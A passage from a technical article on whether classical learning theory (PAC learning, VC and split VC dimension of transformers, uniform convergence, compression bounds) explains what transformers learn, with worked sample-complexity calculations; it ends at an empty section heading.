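# Can classical learning theory explain what transformers learn? PAC learning, VC and Littlestone dimension, sparsity and kernels

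## What a learning-theory explanation of a transformer has to say

Learning theory studies mathematically how a procedure can get from examples to a rule that also works on new cases. Its classical results concern how many examples a learner needs, which rules it can express and how much computation it takes to find a good one. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, came out of engineering and owe little to those results. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that classical theory works best for simple models with few parameters, while neural networks have very many and predict new data better than the classical guarantees can explain. Some classical concepts can still explain more about transformers than others. Judging how much each one explains requires an exact description of what a transformer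 computes and of what it means to learn.

### The transformer as a function

A transformer takes a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a probability for each possible next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Most language models use a decoder-only version, which *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction* (2024) describes as a stack of blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

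A transformer first replaces each of the $n$ tokens with a vector of numbers, its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without the position vectors, attention would treat the input as an unordered collection.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the output is

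$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Row $i$ of $QK^{\top}$ holds the dot products of position $i$'s query with every key. The softmax turns a row of scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$ into the weights $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which are positive and sum to one, and the output at position $i$ is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Scores of 3, 0 and 0, for instance, give weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the output is close to a copy of one value vector. Equal scores give a plain average.

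Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from becoming too large as $d_k$ grows. Vaswani and colleagues point out that the dot product of two random vectors with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 has variance $d_k$, and that very large scores would push the softmax to where its gradient almost vanishes. A mask sets the scores of later positions to $-\infty$, so that no position uses tokens it is supposed to predict. Each layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel; the original model had eight, with $d_k = 64$.

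The feed-forward layer then applies $\max(0,\,xA_1+b_1)A_2+b_2$ to each position separately, where the matrices $A_1, A_2$ and vectors $b_1, b_2$ are learned. Both kinds of layer add their output to their input, and a normalization step keeps the numbers from growing. After the last block, one more matrix and a softmax produce the next-token probabilities. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives essentially complete pseudocode in about 50 lines. Two trained transformers with the same architecture therefore differ only in their weights.

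Training sets those weights by next-token prediction. At each position in a training text, the network's loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 when $p$ is 0.25 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. The average of these losses is the cross-entropy loss, and gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly shifting all $W$ weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on a batch of text.

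To apply learning theory to a transformer, we hold the architecture fixed and let the weights vary. Each setting of the weights defines one function from strings to predictions, and the set of all these functions is the transformer's hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$.

### PAC learning and the price of a large class

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave the computational definition of learning that most later work builds on, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An unknown distribution $D$ generates inputs, and an unknown target function labels them. The learner sees $m$ independent labeled examples and returns a function $h$, whose error is the probability that $h$ mislabels a fresh input from $D$. A class $\mathcal{H}$ is PAC learnable if, for every error level $\varepsilon$ and every failure probability $\delta$, there is a number $m$ such that some learner,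 given $m$ examples, returns a function with error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The same $m$ must work for every distribution and every target in $\mathcal{H}$. The smallest such $m$ is the sample complexity.

Both tolerances are unavoidable. An unlucky sample can misrepresent the distribution, hence $\delta$, and even a good sample can miss rare inputs, hence $\varepsilon$.

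So far we have assumed that the target belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, which is called the realizable case. The agnostic case drops this assumption and only requires the learner's error to come within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best function in $\mathcal{H}$, however large that is. Ordinary text falls under the agnostic case because the same opening words continue in many ways, so no function predicts every next token. Arithmetic and logic problems with one right answer fit the realizable case, which *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) uses to study models that write out a chain of tokens before a yes-or-no answer.

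For a finite class in the realizable case a few lines give a guarantee. Let the learner return any function in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes no mistake on the $m$ examples, and call a function bad if its error is at least $\varepsilon$. A bad function labels one random example correctly with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so it gets through all $m$ of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their chances (the union bound), and $\mathcal{H}$ contains at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ bad functions. The chance that any bad function gets through is therefore at most $|\mathcal{H}|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

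$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Take a concrete task. The input is a string of 400 random bits, and the label is 1 exactly when three particular bits are all 1. The learner knows the form of the rule but not which three bits matter. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, gave transformers this task. The number of candidate rules is the number of triples,

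$$|\mathcal{H}| = \binom{400}{3} = \frac{400\cdot 399\cdot 398}{6} = 10{,}586{,}800,$$

and its natural logarithm is only 16.2. For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)=\ln 20\approx 3.0$. An error below 5% then takes $19.17/0.05$, or 384 examples.

We can do better on uniformly random bits, because any two different ANDs of three bits disagree on at least one input in eight. They disagree least when they share two of their bits. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/8$ therefore eliminates every wrong triple, and 154 examples are enough to identify the rule exactly. No learner could identify it from fewer than 24, since each label carries at most one bit of information and picking one triple out of ten million takes more than 23. One of the transformers trained by Edelman and colleagues learned the rule from 200 examples, which is of the same order.

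The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of triples. Doubling the input to 800 bits therefore multiplies the number of triples by eight but raises the requirement only from 154 examples to 171.

Giving up realizability is expensive. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

examples bring the training error of every function in the class within $\varepsilon$ of its true error, whatever process produced the labels. For the 400-bit task with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ that is 3,973 examples, about ten times the realizable figure, and the function with the lowest training error is then guaranteed only to be within ten percentage points of the best. In the realizable case a single mistake rules a function out. With noisy labels even the best function makes mistakes, and the learner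 has to compare averages whose random fluctuations shrink only as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

The figure of 154 examples came from counting only triples, as though the learner could return nothing but an AND of three bits. A transformer can return far more functions. If it has a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, its class has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ members, so $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about 11 million, and the same formula with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ gives about 89 million examples. Both guarantees are correct for the classes they describe. Which one is relevant to the network depends on what training does with those million weights.

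This bound can be repaired in two ways. If the weights are real numbers, $\mathcal{H}$ is infinite, but VC dimension, which measures how many labelings a class can produce, can replace $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$. Alternatively, we can assign each function $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$ before seeing data, and replace $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ with $\ln(1/P(h))$ in the bound for that function. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that bounds of this second type suit very large models because they depend on which functions are likely, not just on how many there are. If a network learns a function with high prior probability, it gets a good guarantee even if its class is enormous.

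### Approximation, estimation, optimization

A learner can go wrong because no function in its class is good, because the sample misled it, or because its algorithm failed to find the function that fits the sample best. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, turn this into an exact sum. Let $f^*$ be the best predictor of any kind, $h^*$ the best one in $\mathcal{H}$, $\hat h$ the function in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest training error, and $\tilde h$ the function that the algorithm returns. Then, on average over training sets,

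$$\mathrm{err}(\tilde h)-\mathrm{err}(f^*) = \underbrace{\mathrm{err}(h^*)-\mathrm{err}(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{err}(\hat h)-\mathrm{err}(h^*)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{err}(\tilde h)-\mathrm{err}(\hat h)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

In the 400-bit task, a learner restricted to ANDs of two bits has an approximation error of 12.5%, which more data cannot reduce. If the learner can use ANDs of three bits, the approximation error is zero, and more examples remove the remaining estimation error. A computer can check all ten million triples against the data, so the optimization error is also zero. Gradient descent doesn't do this search, and its optimization error is an open question.

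Reducing one of these terms can increase another. A larger class lowers approximation error but typically raises estimation error and computing time. Stopping the optimizer early raises optimization error, but Bottou and Bousquet show that it can lower the total error when time is the main constraint, because the learner can use the time saved to process more examples.

Most of the concepts of learning theory bear on one or two of the three terms:

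- VC dimension bounds estimation error. Littlestone dimension plays the corresponding role when examples arrive one at a time in the worst possible order. PAC-Bayes bounds also concern estimation, but they charge a trained network for its distance from a prior fixed in advance, often measured as compressed size. Chain-of-thought supervision, in which the training examples show intermediate tokens as well as the answer, reduces the number of examples needed.
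- Sparse functions, which depend on only a few positions of a long input, concern approximation and estimation together: the network has to be able to express them, and there have to be few enough of them.
- Statistical queries, which are requests for approximate averages over the data, model what gradient methods can see and so yield lower bounds on the work of optimization.
- The neural tangent kernel, a similarity between inputs computed from the network's gradients, covers optimization and estimation at once, though only for training in which the network's internal features hardly change.

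Average sensitivity, the expected number of input bits whose flip changes a function's output, fits less neatly into Bottou and Bousquet's framework. They assume for simplicity that a single function $\hat h$ has the lowest training error, but a large network can usually fit its data perfectly in many ways, and these fits can differ widely on new inputs. Sensitivity is one proposed explanation for which of them training produces.

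### Four tests for an explanation

A theorem can hold for every transformer and still explain nothing about what transformers do. Suppose a network has seen 154 examples of the hidden AND. The AND itself fits them perfectly, but so does a lookup table that stores the 154 strings with their labels and answers 0 to everything else. The table is wrong on every new input whose label is 1, which is about 12.5% of new inputs. A large enough transformer can represent either function. An explanation has to pick out the functions that transformers learn from all those they could represent. A theorem that networks can approximate nearly any function does not do this. Zhao observes that worst-case counting cannot do it either, because it leaves out the data distribution, the path of the optimizer and the solution at which training ends.

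The explanation should also give realistic numbers of examples. Here, 154 is realistic for the hidden AND and 89 million is not. Zhao notes that VC bounds become informative only when the number of examples is at least on the order of the number of parameters, while many networks in use have far more parameters than examples. Below that point the bound is vacuous, guaranteeing only, say, that the error is at most 100%. A theory whose constants are too large can still partly succeed if it gets the trend right. For instance, an experiment can refute the claim that doubling the input adds a small fixed number to the examples needed.

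A learning-theory explanation also has to address whether gradient descent can reach the solution. Valiant's original definition required learning to take a polynomial number of steps, but many later treatments count examples and ignore computation. Replacing AND with XOR in the 400-bit task shows why this omission matters. The label is now 1 when an odd number of the three hidden bits are 1. There are as many candidate rules as before, and any two disagree on half of all inputs, so the finite-class bound falls from 154 examples to 39. XOR is therefore easier when measured by examples, but it is much harder for gradient methods because no single bit or pair of bits has any correlation with the label to guide the learner towards the answer.

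Finally, an explanation should cover inputs unlike the training data. PAC guarantees apply only to the distribution that supplied the examples, but people use language models well outside it. Suppose the true rule is the AND of hidden bits 5, 90 and 212, and bit 212 equals bit 301 in every training string. The AND of bits 5, 90 and 301 then also has zero error by the PAC standard. On new strings in which all the bits are independent, the two rules disagree one time in eight, and no amount of the original data could distinguish them. According to Zhao, a guarantee for the new distribution would require low error on the training distribution, a bound on how far the two distributions differ, and some function that does well on both. For language models, the change may be a longer prompt, an unfamiliar dialect or a new software tool, and people can seldom measure either the difference between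 the distributions or how well a single function could do on both.

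## VC dimension: how many labelings a transformer can produce

VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, can be used to bound the sample complexity of transformers with real weights. It is based on counting the ways a class can label a finite set of inputs. Two weight settings that give the same labels on the set count as one.

### Shattering

A class of yes-no functions shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labeling of them. Its VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

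A threshold on the number line labels $x$ with 1 when $x<a$ and with 0 otherwise. A single point can get either label, depending on which side of it we put $a$. With two points, no threshold gives 0 to the left one and 1 to the right one, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. Intervals, which give 1 to the points between $a$ and $b$ and 0 to the rest, can label two points in all four ways. With three points, no interval gives 1 to the outer two and 0 to the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

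Ten points have 1,024 possible labelings, of which thresholds produce 11 and intervals 56. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N}{i}$ labelings of $N$ points, and for $N>d+1$ this is at most $(eN/d)^d$. The number of labelings can double with each new point up to $d$ points, but after that it grows at most as a power of $N$.

A class needs at least $2^N$ functions to shatter $N$ inputs, so the VC dimension of a finite class is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{H}|$. For the ANDs of three bits out of 400, the VC dimension is therefore at most 23. It is also at least 21, because we can construct 21 inputs that the class shatters. We divide 384 of the positions into three blocks of 128 and construct seven inputs for each block. Across those seven inputs, each position in the block has a different one of the 128 possible patterns of seven bits, and every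 position outside the block is 1. If we pick one hidden bit from each block, the AND labels each block's seven inputs with the pattern at the position picked in that block. We can pick the three positions independently, so the ANDs can produce every labeling of the 21 inputs.

The VC dimension of a class can exceed its number of parameters, though the two are equal for thresholds (one) and intervals (two). *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of the functions $\lceil 0.5\sin(\theta x)\rceil$, which have a single parameter $\theta$ and infinite VC dimension. A real number has infinitely many digits, and the sine can turn them into labels. A transformer with real weights could in principle have infinite VC dimension for the same reason.

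### From labelings to examples

A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the dimension then fixes the sample complexity up to constant factors. In the usual notation, $O(\cdot)$ means at most a constant times the expression, $\Omega(\cdot)$ at least a constant times it, and $\Theta(\cdot)$ both:

$$m_{\text{realizable}}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),\qquad m_{\text{agnostic}}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

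Shattering explains why fewer examples are not enough. Suppose a class shatters $2m$ inputs and the data are uniform over them. A sample of $m$ examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen, and its labels give no information about the rest because some function in the class matches every possible completion. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that for any learner, there is a target on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For the upper bound, Sauer's lemma allows the union bound to be applied to labelings instead of functions. There are at most about $(em/d)^d$ labelings, so $d$ replaces $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$, originally with an extra factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in the realizable case. Hanneke (2015) removed that factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*.

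The agnostic case can require more examples even when the labels have no noise. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that follow a fixed rule outside the class. It cites an earlier result that for every $d$, some class of VC dimension $d$ still needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples in this setting. A model that cannot quite express a fixed rule may therefore also need the larger number of examples.

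### Hard attention and the cost of a longer context

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, calculate the VC dimension of a transformer with real weights and one yes-no output. They replace softmax with hard attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score and averages the values if several positions tie. They also leave out layer normalization and treat the position vectors as fixed. Every such architecture with $W$ weights and depth $L$ has VC dimension

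$$O\big(LW\log(nW)\big),$$

and some architecture within the same limits reaches $\Omega\big(LW\log(nW/L)\big)$.

The proof of the upper bound fixes $N$ inputs and treats the network as a function of its weights. As the weights vary, two operations can switch abruptly. A ReLU, the $\max(0,\cdot)$ in the feed-forward layer, turns on or off when its input changes sign, and an attention head moves to another position when two scores change order. As long as nothing switches, the network only adds and multiplies, so each output is a polynomial in the weights whose degree is proportional to $L$. Yang and colleagues divide the $W$-dimensional space of weight settings into regions where nothing switches, and count the regions.

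The count uses Warren's theorem, which bounds the number of sign patterns a set of polynomials can produce. With a single weight, $p$ polynomials of degree $D$ have at most $pD$ roots in total, which cut the line into at most $pD+1$ intervals. The signs are constant on each interval and may differ at each root, so they form at most $2pD+1$ patterns, far fewer than $2^p$ when $p$ is large. With $W$ weights and $p\ge W$, Warren's theorem gives a bound of $2(2epD/W)^W$ patterns.

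In each layer, an attention head has $n$ queries and compares up to about $n^2/2$ pairs of keys for each one. There are at most on the order of $W$ heads, so the $N$ inputs require $O(NWn^3)$ comparisons, while the ReLUs add only $O(NWn)$. The factor $W$ cancels in Warren's formula, so the attention comparisons in one layer multiply the number of regions by at most roughly $(Nn^3L)^W$, and the ReLUs multiply it by a smaller factor. Over $L$ layers, the logarithm of the number of regions is at most of order $LW(\log N+\log n+\log L)$, since the cube only triples $\log n$. Applying the theorem again bounds the number of labelings within each region. A network that shatters the $N$ inputs must produce $2^N$ labelings, so $N$ is at most of this order, and solving for $N$ gives the stated bound.

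For the lower bound, they construct a transformer that looks up its labels, using the same pointer trick as for the hidden AND. Let $n=9$, and number the first eight positions from 0 to 7. Make three versions of the input. In version $i$, position $t$ holds the $i$-th binary digit of $t$, counting from the last, along with the numbers $t$ and $-t^2$. Suppose we want to give the three versions the labels 1, 0 and 1. Those are the binary digits of 5, so we store $r=5$ in a weight and give position $t$ the attention score $2rt-t^2$. The score is 25 at position 5 and 24 at positions 4 and 6, so the head attends to position 5, where it reads 1 in the first version, 0 in the second and 1 in the third. One lookup therefore sets three labels, and in a context of length $n$ it can set $\lfloor\log_2(n-1)\rfloor$.

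A single weight can store an address for every layer as successive digits in base $2n$. In base 18, for example, $r=5+2/18\approx 5.11$ stores the addresses 5 and 2. The first layer attends to the position nearest to 5.11, which is 5. The feed-forward layer subtracts 5 and multiplies by 18, leaving 2 for the next layer. Each input also specifies which layer's reading to output. A number of weights proportional to $W$ can each store such a list, giving on the order of $LW\log n$ labels. The ordinary ReLU networks contained in the transformer supply the remaining $LW\log(W/L)$.

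A transformer's VC dimension, and so the number of examples it may need, grows with the context length $n$, even though the model uses the same weights for short and long inputs. Edelman and colleagues had already shown that the VC dimension grows at least as fast as $\log n$ for a fixed number of weights, but $\log n$ could still have been a small separate term. Yang and colleagues show that it multiplies $LW$. ReLU networks without attention already have a VC dimension of order $LW\log W$ at most, so attention adds little unless $n$ is enormous. Other bounds avoid the dependence on $n$ by limiting the size of the weights. Yang and colleagues also treat models that write out a chain of thought.

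### Softmax attention

Softmax attention averages all the positions using weights that contain exponentials, so the outputs are no longer piecewise polynomial. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) still prove that a softmax transformer with real weights and any fixed number of layers has VC dimension $O(n^4)$, where the constant depends on the architecture. The result also covers layer normalization.

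A softmax head computes about $n^2$ exponentials, one for each pair of positions. A theorem of Khovanskii limits the number of separate pieces that the solutions of equations with $q$ exponentials can form. The logarithm of that limit grows as $q^2$, which is $n^4$ when $q$ is about $n^2$. A theorem of Karpinski and Macintyre then converts the limit on the number of pieces into a bound on VC dimension.

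Dooley and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $n$, but they do so by choosing new position vectors for each target function, which the hard-attention theorem does not allow. The gap between $n$ and $n^4$ remains open.

The upper bound rules out some functions. A function of a string is symmetric if it depends only on how often each symbol occurs. With six symbols and strings of length $n$, there are $\binom{n+5}{5}$ possible sets of counts, or 3,003 when $n=10$. If we take one string for each set of counts, symmetric functions can label these strings in any way, so they shatter a set whose size grows as $n^5$. The VC dimension of a fixed architecture grows at most as $n^4$, so it is smaller than this set once $n$ is large enough. There are therefore symmetric functions on six symbols that no fixed-size transformer can express at every length, even with new weights and position vectors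 for each length.

The argument proves that such functions exist but gives no example, and some of them may be uncomputable. By contrast, Dooley and colleagues show that transformers can express every symmetric function with one symbol, and also with two symbols if the position vectors may depend on the function. For three to five symbols, the $n^4$ bound does not rule out any symmetric function.

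### The capacity of one trained model

VC dimension describes an architecture before training. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to a single function by treating part of the function's input as if it were weights. For any split of the $n$ input positions into two groups, each way of filling the second group gives a function of the first group alone, and these functions form a class with an ordinary VC dimension. The split VC dimension is the largest VC dimension over all splits. For a language model, it measures how much one part of a prompt can change the model's answers to the rest.

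Their example is $f=(x_1\wedge x_2)\oplus(x_3\wedge x_4)$, where $\wedge$ is AND and $\oplus$ is XOR. Let $x_2$ and $x_4$ be the weights. On the input $x_1=1,\,x_3=0$ the function returns $x_2$, and on $x_1=0,\,x_3=1$ it returns $x_4$, so the four settings of the weights produce all four labelings of these two inputs. Three distinct inputs would require at least two input positions, leaving at most two for the weights. Two weights have only four settings, which cannot produce all eight labelings of three inputs, so the split VC dimension is 2.

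Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that, even with infinitely precise arithmetic, a one-layer softmax transformer needs many heads, long embeddings or a large output network to compute a function with a high split VC dimension. One such function takes a list of bits followed by a number $k$ and returns the $k$-th bit. Its split VC dimension is high because, when the list is treated as the weights, it can give the values of $k$ any labels. Yet Dooley and colleagues build a small one-layer transformer that computes this function. The two results are compatible because the impossibility proof applies to transformers that output the answer at an extra blank token, while Dooley and colleagues' transformer outputs it at the token that holds $k$.

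For trained models with more layers, Dooley and colleagues bound the split VC dimension by $O(n^6)$. Over a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, this bound rules out no functions, because only $|\Sigma|^n$ strings can serve as weights, so every function already has split VC dimension at most $n\log_2|\Sigma|$. They do prove limits for real-number inputs. For example, no fixed transformer can return the $b(n)$-th binary digit of its first input as $n$ grows if $b(n)$ grows faster than $n^4$. Over a finite alphabet, a strong enough impossibility proof for a specific task would also be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, which helps explain why such proofs are scarce.

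### A model with seven billion weights

For a model with $W=7\times10^9$, $L=32$ and $n=8{,}192$, we can compare the formulas by dropping the unknown constants and using base-2 logarithms. For softmax, the proof by Dooley and colleagues handles up to $W$ equations at once, each with its own exponentials, so the constant in front of $n^4$ contains at least $W^2$.

| Basis of the estimate | Formula | Value |
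|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, upper bound (Yang and colleagues) | $LW\log_2(nW)$ | $1.0\times10^{13}$ |
| Hard attention, lower bound (Yang and colleagues) | $LW\log_2(nW/L)$ | $9.1\times10^{12}$ |
| Softmax, upper bound (Dooley and colleagues) | $W^2n^4$ | $2\times10^{35}$ |
| 16-bit weights, simple count | $16W$ | $1.1\times10^{11}$ |

The bound in the last row can be derived without any theory of attention. There are at most $2^{16W}$ settings of the weights, so the VC dimension is at most $16W$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the discretization trick and recommend it for rough estimates. Here it gives about 1/90 of the hard-attention upper bound.

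It is also about 80 times smaller than the lower bound, but the two figures are consistent because they describe different classes. The lower bound requires real-valued weights. With $n=8{,}192$, the retrieval construction sets 12 labels per lookup and packs 32 lookups into one weight, so one weight determines 384 labels. Each address in base 16,384 takes 14 bits, so the weight needs 448 bits. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so it can determine at most 16 labels.

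The simple count gives a smaller number than the hard-attention formula whenever $L\log_2(nW)$ is more than 16. Even with a single layer, the formula gives the smaller number only if $nW$ is below 65,536. The count also covers softmax, normalization and any activation function, and it does not depend on context length. In the hard-attention formula, doubling the context to 16,384 tokens adds about 2%. With 16-bit weights, the VC dimension may still grow with the context, but it cannot exceed $1.1\times10^{11}$.

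That ceiling equals the size of the file that stores the weights, 112 billion bits or 14 gigabytes. The same bound applies to any program with 14 gigabytes of adjustable settings. Trained models may not use all of those bits. Dooley and colleagues point out that developers routinely round the weights of language models to lower precision without a catastrophic loss of accuracy, which would be surprising if the models relied on long strings of digits as the retrieval construction does.

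Given this file size, the finite-class formula for the realizable case requires about 1.6 trillion independent labeled strings to guarantee an error below 5% with 95% confidence. It requires about 160 billion even to guarantee an error below 50%, the error rate of coin flips.

### Capacity as an explanation

VC dimension can help show what trained transformers cannot do. If no setting of the weights computes a function, neither more data nor a better optimizer will make the model compute it. The limits on symmetric functions and on reading distant digits apply to every trained model with the relevant architecture.

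The VC dimension is much less useful for predicting which of the possible functions a transformer learns, because it counts every weight setting equally, whether the setting computes the hidden AND or a lookup table of memorized examples. The VC dimension of the class would also be the same if the labels were assigned by coin flip, which researchers have tried with neural networks.

One transformer learned the AND from 200 examples, about as many as we would expect for a class with a VC dimension between 21 and 23. The much larger class of everything the transformer can compute does not predict this figure. VC dimension gives a realistic estimate once we know that training stays among simple rules, but it doesn't explain why training would. It better accounts for the trend with context length, since real-valued hard attention adds only a logarithmic factor.

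The lower bounds guarantee that some distribution and some target require many examples, but they do not show that learning from ordinary text does. In the retrieval construction, the hard inputs are contexts that list binary numbers in order, and the targets assign arbitrary labels to them. Natural language has regularities that such data lack, and a bound that holds for every distribution cannot account for them.

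The calculation also leaves out training. Yang and colleagues state that they ignore the computational problem of finding weights that fit the data. Their retrieval construction uses weights set by hand to hundreds of digits, and it is not evidence that gradient descent could find anything similar. The bound of 23 on the VC dimension applies to both the AND and the XOR of three hidden bits, although the XOR is much harder to learn with gradient methods.

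The guarantee holds for every distribution but, like all PAC guarantees, it requires the test inputs to come from the same distribution as the training examples.

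## Why capacity bounds fail on trained networks, and what compression bounds add

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. An image network with about 1.65 million weights learned all the random labels, but it was right on only 9.8% of test images, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network again fitted every training image, but it was right on 86% of test images.

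The generalization gap was therefore about 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with the true labels, using the same architecture, images and optimizer. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class has to cover both runs, so it cannot be lower than about 90 points. Rademacher complexity, a classical measure of how well a class can fit random labels on the given inputs, has the same problem because this network fits random labels perfectly. The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain the difference either. Adding a penalty on large weights and randomly cropping the images raised test accuracy on the true labels only from 86% to 89%.

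### The limits of uniform convergence

Capacity bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once. Training never reaches most of the functions a network can express, so this requirement can be limited to the functions that the training algorithm returns on typical data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* that uniform convergence can fail even with this restriction.

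We can see why in a simplified version of their example. Each input has a label $y=\pm1$, one signal coordinate equal to $0.0707y$, and a million noise coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance $10^{-6}$, so the squared length of the noise is about 1. A linear classifier takes one step of gradient descent from zero on 100 examples, which makes its weight vector proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$. On a fresh input, the signal contributes $100\times0.0707^2=0.5$ to the score of the correct label. The noise contributes only about $\pm0.01$, because a new noise vector is almost perpendicular to all the old ones, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

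Suppose the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set is reversed. The signal still contributes 0.5, but the classifier's weights contain each example's original noise, so the reversed noise contributes about $-1$. The classifier therefore gets all 100 reversed examples wrong, even though the reversed set was as likely to occur as the original. So for almost any dataset $S$, there is an equally likely dataset from which the algorithm would learn a function with true error near zero but 100% error on $S$. A uniform bound has to allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between these two errors, although the algorithm learns the task almost perfectly. Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network trained to separate two concentric spheres.

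*Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for large networks, no bound that depends only on the training set and the learned function can be close to the true error for all algorithms and all distributions. Suppose a network has learned the AND of three hidden bits from 154 examples. The true rule may be that AND, or it may match the AND on those 154 strings and take random values elsewhere. The network's error is zero in the first case and about 50% in the second, but the bound has the same value in both. Even a bound that also depends on the algorithm cannot be tight for every distribution if the algorithm does well on a rich enough family of them.

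A bound can still hold for every distribution and be tight for some of them. Compression bounds are of this kind.

### From a count to a file size

To derive such a bound, fix a function $h$ before seeing the data, and let its loss lie in an interval of length $\Delta$. For the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, $\Delta=1$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss of $h$ on $m$ independent examples falls short of its true average by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2mt^2/\Delta^2}$. The proof for finite classes allows every function the same probability of failure. Here we allow $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$, where $P$ is a prior fixed in advance, and solve for $t$. The allowances add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function satisfies

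$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\le\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}$ is the average loss on the training data. Since the inequality holds for all functions at once, it holds for the one that training returns.

We can build the prior from a file format in which no complete file is the beginning of another. Let $B(h)$ be the length in bits of the file that encodes $h$. By Kraft's inequality, the values $2^{-B(h)}$ add up to at most 1, so we can use them as prior weights, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ becomes $B(h)\ln 2$. The bound on the gap therefore depends on the ratio of compressed bits to examples. General PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single function with a distribution over functions and include a term that grows with that distribution's divergence from the prior.

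The seven-billion-weight model of the VC calculation takes up $1.1\times10^{11}$ bits at 16 bits per weight. With 1.2 trillion training tokens, treated for now as independent examples, and 0-1 loss, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.1\times10^{11}\times0.693}{2\times1.2\times10^{12}}}\approx0.18.$$

So without compression, the share of next tokens that the model gets wrong is at most 18 percentage points higher on fresh data than on the training data. Rounding each weight to 2 bits divides the file size by eight and this bound by $\sqrt8$, to about 6 points, as long as the rounded model still has a low training error.

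The bound also distinguishes the two runs of Zhang and colleagues. A random choice among ten categories carries $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits, so a network that reproduces 50,000 random labels almost certainly needs a file of at least about 166,000 bits. That length gives a gap of $\sqrt{\ln(10)/2}=1.07$, which is vacuous, as it should be. A network that has learned real regularities can have a shorter file, although the bound doesn't imply that it will.

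For the linear classifier with a million noise coordinates, no choice of prior gives a useful guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality limits deviations in both directions, so the failure on the reversed data means nearly every such classifier has a file too long for the bound to be informative. But if we round the noise weights to zero, the remaining classifier needs only a few bits and makes no mistakes. The guarantee is for this compressed classifier, not for the original. The language-model results below likewise apply to a rounded or otherwise simplified model, and the simplification may remove some of what the original had memorized.

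### Why tokens are not independent examples

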